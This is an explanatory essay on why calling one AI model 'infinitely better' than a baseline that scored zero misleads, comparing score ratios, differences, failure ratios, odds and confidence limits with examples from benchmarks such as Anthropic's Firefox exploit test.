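# Is a model that solves what a weaker model cannot "infinitely better"? Comparing AI capability when the baseline scores zero

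## What the claim says and what it assumes

People sometimes call one artificial intelligence (AI) model "infinitely better" than another. They usually mean that the stronger model solved some of the problems on a test and the weaker model solved none. The phrase comes from dividing the stronger model's score by the weaker model's score of zero.

In an invented example, three models attempt the same 100 problems. Model A solves none, model B solves 5, and model C solves 60. C solves 12 times as many problems as B, but neither score can be divided by A's, which is zero. By the usual way of speaking, B and C are both infinitely better than A, and equally so.

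### Division by zero

Dividing 60 by 5 means finding the number that gives 60 when multiplied by 5. Dividing 5 by 0 would mean finding a number that gives 5 when multiplied by 0. No such number exists, because every number times 0 is 0, so mathematicians leave 5/0 undefined. The percentage increase from A to B is also undefined, because it is the difference between their scores divided by A's score, which is 0.

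The word "infinite" comes from a limit, which describes how one quantity behaves as another approaches some value. Suppose the test had many thousands of problems, so that A could score a small fraction of one percent, while B still scored 5% and C 60%.

| A's score | B's score divided by A's | C's score divided by A's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 600 |
| 0.01% | 500 | 6,000 |
| 0.001% | 5,000 | 60,000 |
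| 0% | undefined ("infinite") | undefined ("infinite") |

Each time A's score shrinks tenfold, both ratios grow tenfold, so they eventually exceed any given number. Mathematicians say that the ratios tend to infinity as A's score approaches zero. This describes how the ratios grow but does not give them a value when the score is zero.

The limit also hides how high the stronger model scored. C's ratio is twelve times B's in every row but the last, where the two entries are the same. A model that solved one problem would get that same entry, as would a model that solved all of them, so "infinitely better than A" shows only that a model's score was above zero.

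Turning the fraction over avoids the undefined result but still hides the difference between B and C. A solves 0/5 as many problems as B and 0/60 as many as C, and both ratios equal zero. If a fourth model, D, also solves nothing, the ratio of D to A is 0/0. Any number could be the answer, since every number times 0 is 0, so the ratio can't show that A and D tied.

### How a test produces a score

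A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for measuring and comparing models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, and each question has a short answer that a grader can check. Other benchmarks set longer tasks. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, takes the code that accompanies a published paper, deletes the paper's own contribution, and uses the deleted code as the standard for models to reach.

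Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the developer of the Claude models, defines a problem (also called a task) as a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. An attempt, or trial, is one go at a problem. Testers often run several attempts because a model's output varies from one run to the next. A model therefore has a success rate on each problem, which is the probability that it solves the problem in one attempt. If a model's success rate were 90% on one problem and 50% on another, its average on a test of just those two problems would be 70%. A single run of that test could score only 0%, 50% or 100%.

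The score is thus an estimate of something that nobody observes directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on question i as

s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the model's average score on that question and ε_i is the luck of the particular attempt, which averages out to zero. Miller then treats the questions themselves as a random sample from an imagined, unlimited pool of similar questions. The average of the recorded scores estimates the model's average over the whole pool.

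This leaves two things a score might estimate, which NIST, the US standards agency, separates in its *New Report* (February 2026). Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider universe of questions like them. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence for a difference in generalized accuracy stays weak, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. In the invented case, "0 out of 100" is the recorded result of A's attempts, and we can only estimate from it A's success rate on those 100 problems or on problems of that kind.

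A model also needs software, called a harness, to take a test. The harness determines which tools the model has, what it keeps in memory and the form in which it receives the problem. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent (a model that acts over many steps, calling tools) means evaluating the model and the harness together. *FrontierCS 2* tested 12 models, each paired with one harness, and ran each pair once per problem, so its scores strictly apply to the pairs rather than to the models alone.

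Finally, Miller remarks that a model's score on a test usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly in relation to other models' scores. The baseline is the weaker or earlier model used for comparison. Miller recommends a table that subtracts the baseline's score from the stronger model's. Other researchers divide by the baseline's score instead, which gives a score ratio. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) introduces a vision benchmark of 17 tasks with five items each. It reports average accuracy of 96.1% for humans and 10.6% for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and describes the human figure as roughly nine times the model's. On 11 of the 17 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored zero, so the ratio for those tasks is undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

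The baseline is often the developer's previous generation of models, meaning its last major release, as GPT-4 was for OpenAI's GPT-5. The research group Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For each step, it looked at how much scores had risen since the previous major version on the benchmarks prominent at the time. Epoch AI calls this approach naive and notes that there is no single objective measure of long-term improvement.

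### Why baselines at or near zero are common

A benchmark on which the best model scores 80% leaves little room to measure improvement, so designers build new ones that current models mostly fail. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a starting accuracy of 0.1% to 10% for the leading models. It also cites advice from Ofir Press, who created the programming benchmark SWE-bench, to aim for "-200%", meaning problems so hard that models could improve threefold and still score zero.

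Low benchmark scores have risen quickly. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on SWE-bench in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. It also reports a top score of 8.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, which was then new. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reported that the leading models had gained 30 percentage points on that exam. Comparing a current model with one from a year or two earlier therefore often means dividing by a very small score.

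ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, is an extreme case. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the games, while the four leading models on the official list at release scored between 0.10% (xAI's Grok 4.20) and 0.50% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6). The scores also depend on how many moves a player needs, so they are not simply the share of games solved. A model that scored 70% on the same list would have 140 times the score of Claude Opus 4.6 and 700 times the score of Grok 4.20, although those two scores differ by only 0.4 percentage points. If the foundation had rounded scores to whole percentages, Grok 4.20 would have been listed at zero, and the same model would have been called "infinitely" better than it instead of "700 times" better.

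Models can also score zero on individual problems in tests where their overall scores are respectable. The best model in *FrontierCS 2*, Claude Opus 5.5, passes 58% of its runs, yet all 12 models scored zero on the same 16 of the 48 problems. The first model to pass one of those 16 will be compared with 12 baselines of zero on that problem.

### The argument in four premises

The claim is a common argument with no particular author. People who make it seldom spell it out, but the full version is as follows.

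1. The weaker model scored zero on the test.
2. A recorded zero means that the model cannot do the task at all.
3. Scores lie on a scale where ratios have meaning.
4. The ratio on this test holds for capability in general.

Therefore the stronger model is infinitely better than the weaker one.

Premise 1 is an observation that A solved none of these problems in a given number of attempts with this harness. Premise 2 is an inference that A's underlying success rate is exactly zero. The argument depends on the rate being exactly zero. "Infinitely better" has one precise sense that avoids dividing by zero, which is that no multiple of the weaker model's success rate ever reaches the stronger model's. This holds if the weaker model's rate is zero, since a million times zero is still zero, but it fails if the rate is even slightly higher. If A would in fact solve one problem in 10,000, then B's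 success rate of 5% is 500 times A's and C's rate of 60% is 6,000 times A's. Both multiples are finite, and calling both models "infinitely better" hides the fact that C's rate is twelve times B's.

Premise 3 is about the word "better", which describes a model's ability. A model that solves 60 problems solves twelve times as many as one that solves 5, but that ratio applies to their abilities only if ability has a true zero, as length does and temperature in degrees Celsius does not.

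Premise 4 extends the result from one test to the model as a whole. Without it, the conclusion would only be "infinitely better at this test". In *An Exam for Active Observers*, for example, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 items and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3. But on the Bounded Face Counting task, Claude Fable 5 solved one of five items and GPT-5.5 solved none, so by division Claude Fable 5 is infinitely better at that task. GPT-5.5 scored above zero on six other tasks. Claude Fable 5 had only two other correct answers, so it scored zero on at least four of those six, and GPT-5.5 is infinitely better at those. These conclusions contradict each other only if they are read as claims about capability in general.

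Someone who accepts the first three premises but rejects premise 4 can still hold that C is infinitely better than A at problems of this one kind. Rejecting premise 2 removes the zero from the denominator, so the comparison is between a small success rate and a larger one.

### The weaker reading

Some people say "infinitely better" to mean only that the stronger model can do something the weaker model cannot do, whatever resources it is given. They use "infinitely" as a figure of speech, as someone might when comparing a phone that makes calls with one that doesn't. This reading doesn't need premises 3 and 4, because it involves no ratio to interpret or generalize.

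The weaker reading still needs premise 2, and the words "at any price" make that premise more demanding. The price of a solution includes the number of attempts and the time and money they take. Anthropic uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which rises with k for any model whose success rate on the problem is above zero. If A would solve a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it can solve that problem at a price, which is 10,000 attempts on average. The weaker reading is true of the problem only if A would fail however many attempts it made.

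The weaker reading also applies to particular problems, not to a test as a whole. If A really cannot solve any of the 100 problems, then B can do 5 things that A cannot and C can do 60, so B and C still differ on this reading. C may not be able to do everything B can, since B's five problems may not be among C's sixty. In practice, the six models in *An Exam for Active Observers* solved sets of items that overlapped only weakly, and no item was solved by all six.

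## Ratios, differences and odds: one experiment, several answers

Dividing one score by another is one of at least five ways statisticians can compare them, and two of the others still work when the baseline scores zero. Which improvements look large also depends on the measure. The results of a cybersecurity test that Anthropic published in April 2026 can make a model look 90 times better, four times better or infinitely better than its predecessor.

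### Five measures

Let p be the baseline's success rate and q the stronger model's, both written as fractions between 0 and 1.

- The score difference is q − p.
- The score ratio is q / p.
- The ratio of failure rates, or failure ratio, is (1 − p) / (1 − q). It counts how many times as often the baseline fails.
- The odds ratio is [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)].
- The difference in log-odds is ln[q / (1 − q)] − ln[p / (1 − p)], which is the logarithm of the odds ratio.

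Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A model that solves 80% of problems has odds of 4, or four successes for each failure. At low success rates, the odds are almost the same as the success rate; MedCalc's *Risk, Odds and Effect Measures* gives odds of about 0.053 for a probability of 0.05. As the success rate approaches 100%, the odds grow without limit, and a model that solves 99% of problems has odds of 99. The logarithm of the odds is zero at a 50% success rate, and it spreads out the success rates near 0% and 100%. Some researchers use it as a scale of ability.

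The odds ratio equals the score ratio multiplied by the failure ratio. When both models score close to 0%, both almost always fail, so the failure ratio is close to 1 and the odds ratio is close to the score ratio. When both score close to 100%, the score ratio is close to 1, so the odds ratio is close to the failure ratio.

| Measure | Both rates near 0% | Both rates near 100% | Undefined when |
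|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference | small | small | never |
| Score ratio | can be very large | close to 1 | p = 0 |
| Failure ratio | close to 1 | can be very large | q = 1 |
| Odds ratio | close to the score ratio | close to the failure ratio | p = 0 or q = 1 |
| Difference in log-odds | can be large | can be large | p = 0 or q = 1 |

The multiplication also explains why, as Martin's *Odds Ratio versus Risk Ratio* tells medical researchers, the odds ratio is always farther from 1 than the ratio of the probabilities, unless both equal 1. If a model improves from solving 50% of problems to solving 75%, its odds triple from 1 to 3, but it solves only one and a half times as many problems.

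The ratio of failure rates also requires dividing by zero when the better model never fails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model solved all 35 challenges drawn from Cybench, a set of security puzzles, in every one of ten trials. The older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.89, according to *Section 3*, a third party's summary of the card's chapter on cybersecurity. Opus 4.5 therefore failed 11% of the time and Mythos Preview never did. By the reasoning behind "infinitely better", this makes Mythos Preview infinitely more reliable, even though Opus 4.5 solves nearly nine challenges in ten.

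Score differences can also hide a gap in capability near the top of a benchmark, where little room is left for improvement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked similar at first because both scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks used to compare them. Harder benchmarks later showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, which are working attacks on flaws in software.

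### Four gains of five points

The table below applies the measures to four improvements of the same size in percentage points.

| Improvement | Score difference | Score ratio | Failure ratio | Odds ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 5% | 5 points | undefined | 1.0526 | undefined | undefined |
| 1% to 6% | 5 points | 6 | 1.0532 | 6.32 | 1.84 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 points | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
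| 90% to 95% | 5 points | 1.06 | 2 | 2.11 | 0.75 |

The four gains are equal when measured by score difference, because in each case the stronger model solves one more problem in every 20. The score ratio falls from top to bottom, while the failure ratio rises. The same happens with any fixed gain d, because the score ratio is 1 + d/p, which falls as p rises, and the failure ratio is 1 + d/(1 − q), which rises with q.

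The odds ratio gives a third order. The gain from 50% to 55% comes last, and the gain from 90% to 95% moves ahead of it. The log-odds give the same order, since taking a logarithm does not change which of two numbers is larger.

The step from 0% to 5% is therefore the largest of the four gains, the smallest, or the same size as the rest, depending on the measure. Its failure ratio is almost the same as that of the step from 1% to 6%, although only the step from 0% has an undefined score ratio.

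The disagreement matters most when someone uses a gain on one test to predict a gain on another. Suppose an old model scores 1% on a hard test and 50% on an easier one, and a new model scores 6% on the hard test. Adding the same five points predicts 55% for the new model on the easier test. Keeping the ratio of failure rates the same predicts 52.5%, and keeping the odds ratio the same predicts 86%. Keeping the ratio of scores the same predicts 300%, which is impossible.

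If the old model scores zero on some third test, a fixed score ratio implies that the new model will also score zero, because six times zero is zero. A fixed odds ratio implies the same. Both ratios are infinite for any gain from zero, so no fixed finite ratio can be used to predict such a gain.

### Relative and absolute risk in medicine

Doctors have the same difficulty when they apply a trial's result to patients who are healthier or sicker than those in the trial. The score ratio corresponds to what they call relative risk, and the score difference to absolute risk difference. Calder and Patel (2024), in *Statistical Thinking Part 2*, warn that small differences in risk can look very impressive and give a false perception of benefit. A drug that lowers a risk from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 halves it but spares only one patient in 10,000.

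*Estimating Risk Ratios and Risk Differences*, a guide in the medical journal JAMA, gives both measures for a study of people whose hearts had stopped outside a hospital. Patients whom ambulance crews took to a hospital during resuscitation survived 0.48 times as often as those they kept treating at the scene, and their survival rate was 4.8 percentage points lower. According to the guide, neither figure is complete without the other. Together they imply that roughly 4% of the first group and 9% of the second survived. Counting deaths instead gives about 96% and 91%, so the first group died only 1.05 times as often.

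The physician and statistician Mindel Sheps wrote about this choice in 1958, asking whether to count the living or the dead. In *Mindel C. Sheps*, Huitfeldt (2022) identifies two formal faults in the usual relative risk. It changes when researchers count the opposite outcome, and multiplying a patient's risk by it can produce a probability above 1, as in the prediction of 300%.

Sheps proposed choosing the ratio according to what the treatment does. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) derives a version of this rule from assumptions about how treatments work in the body. If a treatment makes an outcome more common, the ratio that counts people without the outcome should stay the same across groups of patients.

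Replacing an old model with a new one makes solved problems more common, so by analogy the ratio to use would be the failure ratio. A simple case shows why. Suppose the new model solves everything that the old one solves, plus a fixed share s of the problems on which the old one fails. Its success rate is then

q = p + s(1 − p)

and the failure ratio is 1/(1 − s), whatever the value of p. With s at 5%, a rise from 0% to 5% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 52.5% or from 90% to 90.5%, and nothing special happens at zero. However, real models need not behave this way. The share of the old model's failures that a new model can fix may depend heavily on which problems are in the test, as Anthropic's results show.

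### Anthropic's Firefox test

The test uses flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser that Mozilla has since fixed. A model receives crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 found in that version, sorted into 50 categories, and has to turn one into a working exploit. The test environment lacks some of the browser's usual defences. Each model makes five attempts from each category, or 250 in all. An attempt earns 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control of the program and 1 for full success.

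*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 181 full successes and 29 partial ones for Mythos Preview. Out of 250 attempts, that is 72.4% for full success and 84.0% with partial success included. Opus 4.6, until then Anthropic's best model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. *Firefox 147*, a third party's page of notes on the system card, gives Opus 4.6's rates as 0.8% for full success and 15.2% with partial success included, as read from the card's charts. If Opus 4.6 also made 250 attempts, 0.8% is two successes.

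Mythos Preview scored 72.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 0.8%, a ratio of 90.5. eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox* reported that Mythos had "scored 90x better" than its predecessor. The difference between the scores is 71.6 percentage points. Opus 4.6 failed 3.6 times as often as Mythos Preview, and the odds ratio is 325.

The ratio of 90 depends almost entirely on Opus 4.6's two successes. With three successes it would have been 60, with one 181, and with none undefined. In all these cases, the score difference would have stayed between 71.2 and 72.4 points. Counts this small have wide confidence intervals, so a repeat of the test could easily have produced any of these ratios.

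Anthropic repeated the test for some models. In the April results, its smaller model Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no full successes and a partial success in 4.4% of attempts. In a newer run, published in May 2026, that figure was 8.8%, and Mythos Preview's combined rate of full and partial successes rose from 84.0% to 86.8%. The ratio of Mythos Preview's score to Sonnet 4.6's therefore fell from 19 to 10, although neither model had changed, while the difference between their scores fell from 79.6 to 78.0 percentage points. Anthropic notes that the new figures "vary slightly" from the old ones, which is accurate in percentage points.

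### The same test without two bugs

Anthropic found that almost all of Mythos Preview's successful attempts relied on the same two bugs, whichever category of crash the model had started from. It therefore ran a second version of the test without the crashes those bugs caused. The table compares Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview in both versions, using the percentages from *Firefox 147*.

| What counts as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Score difference | Score ratio | Failure ratio | Odds ratio |
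|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, all bugs | 0.8% | 72.4% | 71.6 points | 90.5 | 3.6 | 325 |
| Full or partial, all bugs | 15.2% | 84.0% | 68.8 points | 5.5 | 5.3 | 29 |
| Full, two bugs removed | about 0% | 4.4% | 4.4 points | undefined | 1.05 | undefined |
| Full or partial, two bugs removed | 7.6% | 85.2% | 77.6 points | 11.2 | 6.2 | 70 |

Without the two bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, and Opus 4.6 went from a few full successes to none. Mythos Preview's lead shrank to 4.4 percentage points, but the ratio of the two scores went from 90 to undefined. Someone who followed only the ratio would wrongly conclude that the lead had become infinite.

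The failure ratio avoids division by zero in both versions of the test, but it fell from 3.6 with the two bugs available to 1.05 without them. If Mythos Preview had fixed the same share of the older model's failures in both versions, the ratio would not have changed. It fixed about 72% of them with the bugs available and about 4% without them, so the ratio from one version would have been useless for predicting the other.

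Removing the bugs also changed which model scored zero. Sonnet 4.6 had no full successes in the original version but succeeded fully in 0.8% of attempts in the second version. If we divide the rates of full success, Mythos Preview was infinitely better than Sonnet 4.6 and 90 times better than Opus 4.6 in the original version. In the second version, it was infinitely better than Opus 4.6 and 5.5 times better than Sonnet 4.6.

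Oddly, Sonnet 4.6 did better with fewer bugs to choose from. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that the model could recognize the two bugs as the most promising but could not exploit them, and that it got further without them because it explored the others more thoroughly. If so, the original zero came partly from how the model divided its effort, and a small change to the test was enough to remove it.

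### Partial success and distinct bugs

Counting partial successes changes the comparison as much as removing the bugs does. In the original version, it lowers the score ratio from 90 to 5.5, because Opus 4.6 achieved partial control far more often than full success. The score difference changes little, from 71.6 points to 68.8. If a partial success counts as half, Opus 4.6 scores 8.0% and Mythos Preview scores 78.2%, a ratio of 9.8.

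We could also count bugs instead of attempts. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could achieve full success with four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could do so with only one, and unreliably. That gives a ratio of four. Counting bugs is reasonable because most of the 181 successes repeated the same two exploits. But it ignores reliability, which accounts for much of the difference between the models, and gives Opus 4.6 full credit for a bug it exploited only occasionally.

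Which figure to use depends on the question. The rate of full success measures how often a single attempt produces a working exploit, and the count of bugs measures how many different flaws a model could exploit. The combined rate matters more if partial control is already dangerous or is a sign that full success is close.

The choice affects comparisons between newer models too. In the results from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 fully succeeded in 1.2% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, a ratio of 7.3 and a difference of 7.6 percentage points. With partial successes included, the rates were 35.2% and 68.8%, a ratio of just under 2 and a difference of 33.6 points. The improvement in full success looks larger when measured by the ratio, while the improvement in the combined rate looks larger when measured by the difference. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that this later model had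 almost as many partial successes on the Firefox test as Anthropic's stronger model, but far fewer full ones.

In June 2026 Anthropic published results that closely match the invented example of models A, B and C. Claude Sonnet 5 had no full successes in 250 attempts, Opus 4.8 had 22 and Claude Mythos 5 had 221. Dividing by Sonnet 5's zero again hides the difference between the other two models, though Mythos 5 succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 also had no full successes and differs from Sonnet 5 only in partial successes, with 22 to Sonnet 5's 33.

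The same publication includes ExploitBench, a test that divides building an exploit into 16 capabilities and counts how many a model demonstrates. Mythos 5 completed 132 full exploits, Opus 4.8 completed 2 and Sonnet 5 completed none. The three models demonstrated an average of 10.80, 5.56 and 4.18 capabilities per attempt. Mythos 5 is 66 times as good as Opus 4.8 by full exploits, but 1.9 times as good by capabilities. Compared with Sonnet 5, it is infinitely better by full exploits and 2.6 times as good by capabilities.

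A score can also be infinitely better as a ratio when the difference is very small. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the resulting crashes on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and no higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten targets. At the fifth level, the score ratio is undefined and the difference is about 0.14 percentage points. On the two lowest levels combined, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes and Opus 4.6 about 250 to 275, a ratio of a little over two.

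Ten successes in 7,000 attempts may still matter a great deal, because each gave complete control over a program with all its known flaws fixed. The ratio and the score difference are both calculated only from counts, so neither includes the value or the harm of a single success.

### The effect of guessing

A model can hardly produce a working exploit by luck, so models that lack the skill score zero on the Firefox test. On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right by guessing, so dividing by its score gives a finite ratio even though it has no skill.

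Let c be the chance of guessing correctly, which is 25% with four options. A model that knows the answers to a fraction p of the questions gets those right, and it also gets a fraction c of the others right by guessing. Its expected score is

p + c(1 − p) = c + (1 − c)p

If the baseline knows none of the answers, it scores 25% on average. A stronger model that knows 10% of them scores 25% plus three quarters of 10%, or 32.5%.

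| Measure | True rates of 0% and 10% | Observed scores of 25% and 32.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference | 10 points | 7.5 points |
| Score ratio | undefined | 1.3 |
| Failure ratio | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Odds ratio | undefined | 1.44 |
| Difference in log-odds | undefined | 0.37 |

The stronger model would score "infinitely" higher than the weaker one on a test with open answers, but only 1.3 times as high on this one. Guessing multiplies every score difference by 1 − c, which is three quarters here. It multiplies both failure rates by the same factor, so the failure ratio stays the same. It also limits the score ratio, because even a perfect model can score only four times as high as a model that guesses among four options, and only twice as high if there are two.

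Researchers can correct for guessing by inverting the formula to estimate the true rate as (observed score − c) / (1 − c), which turns 32.5% back into 10%. This correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random from all the options. But a model that can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance on that question, and one that favors a wrong option may do worse than chance. A model that leaves a question blank gains nothing from luck.

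When the chance rate is hard to calculate in advance, researchers can sometimes measure it. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, compared the sequences of steps that AI agents take when given the same task in different languages. Even sequences from unrelated tasks agreed more than half the time. They measured this chance agreement from their own data, and correcting for it reduced their main estimate of consistency across languages to about a fifth. They also found that the apparent ranking of the smaller models came largely from chance agreement.

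Correcting for guessing brings back the problem of small denominators. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions will get 25 right on average, but could easily get 22 or 28. The corrected rate is −4% for 22 correct answers, 0% for 25 and 4% for 28. If the stronger model's corrected rate is 10%, chance alone determines whether its score ratio over this baseline is −2.5, undefined or 2.5.

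## What a score of zero shows about the true success rate

A model with a low success rate will usually score zero too, so a recorded zero doesn't establish Premise 2's claim that the success rate is exactly zero. If model A solves one problem in 10,000 on average, it will still fail all 100 of its attempts 99% of the time. A hundred failures rule out high success rates but not low ones, and statisticians can calculate the approximate boundary between them.

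### The rule of three

Suppose a model has the same success rate p at every attempt, and no attempt affects another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with n failures, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

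p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of n failures in a row would be less than about 5%. This is what "95% confidence" means here. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because that chance also depends on how likely each rate was before the test.

| Attempts, all failed | Rule of three | Exact solution |
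|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A model that fails ten times in a row might still solve a quarter of such problems. Lowering this upper limit on the true success rate tenfold takes about ten times as many failures, and no number of failures lowers it to zero.

The approximation is poor for very small n. For a single attempt it gives 300%, while the exact value is 95%. *FrontierCS 2* ran each model once per problem, so a model's zero on a problem excludes only success rates above 95%.

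The rule is common in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug safety specialists, explains that a drug may have a side effect that nobody suffered during its trials, and that 3/n is the upper limit on the risk. Regulators also use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale. The guide warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper limit and not an estimate. Likewise, if a model fails all 250 attempts, 1.2% is only an upper limit on its success rate.

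The 95% confidence level is only a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* prefers the exact formula because it works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

### Error bars that vanish at zero

Many AI researchers calculate error bars in a way that fails for a recorded zero. Miller's 2024 article encouraged them to report uncertainty at all, using the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For a test marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score s is

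√(s(1 − s)/n)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of s. When s is zero, so is the standard error. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, whether the model failed three times or 3,000 times.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argued against using this method on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 sets of test results from models whose true success rates they had chosen, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

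The same faults appear in real results. On a benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools, some models' error bars had no width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples at random from the recorded results, doesn't help when every result is zero, because every new sample is also all zeros.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed score. After n failures and no successes, its upper limit at 95% confidence is 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 7.1% after 50 failures. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior (how likely each success rate was considered to be before the test) and updates it with the results.

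### Exact limits and prior assumptions

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every success rate that the results do not rule out in an exact test. It allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so after n attempts that all fail, its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. The rule of three gives a smaller upper limit because it puts the whole 5% on one side, which is reasonable when only an upper limit is needed. The Clopper-Pearson interval needs no prior, but it assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same success rate. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but is often wider than necessary.

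Laplace's method starts from a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, its estimate is 1/(n + 2), as if the model had made two more attempts and succeeded once. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. Using it is equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure, so the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1).

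| Attempts, all failed | Clopper-Pearson limit | Laplace estimate | Laplace 95% limit | Jeffreys estimate | Jeffreys 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.8% | 8.3% | 23.8% | 4.5% | 17.1% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 1.9% | 5.7% | 0.98% | 3.8% |
| 250 | 1.5% | 0.40% | 1.2% | 0.20% | 0.76% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.05% | 0.19% |

Laplace's estimate stays about twice as high as the Jeffreys estimate, even after 1,000 failures. Because the model has no successes, the only success counted in either estimate comes from the prior, which adds one success in Laplace's estimate and half a success in the Jeffreys estimate.

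Under both priors, the probability that the rate is exactly zero is itself zero, and no number of failures can change that. Anyone who wants the data to support premise 2 has to start with some probability w that the rate is exactly zero. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over all other rates, the probability of exactly zero after n failures is

w / [w + (1 − w)/(n + 1)]

If someone starts with a 1% probability that the true success rate is exactly zero, and treats all other rates as equally likely, ten failures raise that probability to 10% and 250 failures raise it to 72%. If they start at 50%, it rises to 92% and 99.6% after the same numbers of failures. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* (Möller and Ahrenfeldt, 2021) compares methods for medical studies in which one group has no cases. It leaves out priors of this kind because the starting probability is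 subjective and strongly affects the result.

These figures also make the case for premise 2 look stronger than it is, because most of the rates in the comparison are high enough that 250 failures easily rule them out. A model with a success rate of one in 10,000 would fail 250 times in a row 97.5% of the time. If that rate were the only alternative to zero, someone who started out 50% confident that the true rate was zero would be 50.6% confident after seeing 250 failures.

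### A lower bound in place of "infinitely"

The results can still show that the stronger model is better by at least some factor. Suppose both models make the same number of attempts, and the stronger one succeeds k times while the baseline never does. Let r be the true ratio of their success rates. If successes are rare, the stronger model will average r successes for every one by the baseline, so any given success belongs to the stronger model with probability r/(1 + r). All k successes belong to it with probability (r/(1 + r))^k. The smallest ratio compatible with the results is the solution of

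(r/(1 + r))^k = 0.025

which is r = x/(1 − x), where x = 0.025^(1/k). The 2.5% is one side of a 95% interval.

| Successes by the stronger model, against none | Smallest compatible ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 2.5 |
| 22 | 5.5 |

One success against none doesn't show which model is better, because even a model with a fortieth of the baseline's success rate could have produced it. It takes six successes against none to rule out that the two models are equally good. If they were, each success would be equally likely to come from either model, and the chance that all five successes came from one particular model, named in advance, would be 1/32, or 3.1%. For six successes it would be 1/64, or 1.6%, which is below the 2.5% threshold.

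Model A and model B could therefore have the same true success rate, even though model B succeeded five times and model A never did. On the Firefox test, Claude Opus 4.8 had 22 full successes and Claude Sonnet 5 had none. If the attempts were independent, these results support a true success rate for Opus 4.8 at least 5.5 times that of Sonnet 5.

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. In the tests on open-source software by Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs out of about 7,000, and Opus 4.6 took complete control of none. This supports a ratio of at least 2.2, as would ten successes against none in a few hundred attempts each. More attempts without a success lower the upper bound on the baseline's success rate, but they also lower the estimate of the stronger model's rate if its count stays at ten.

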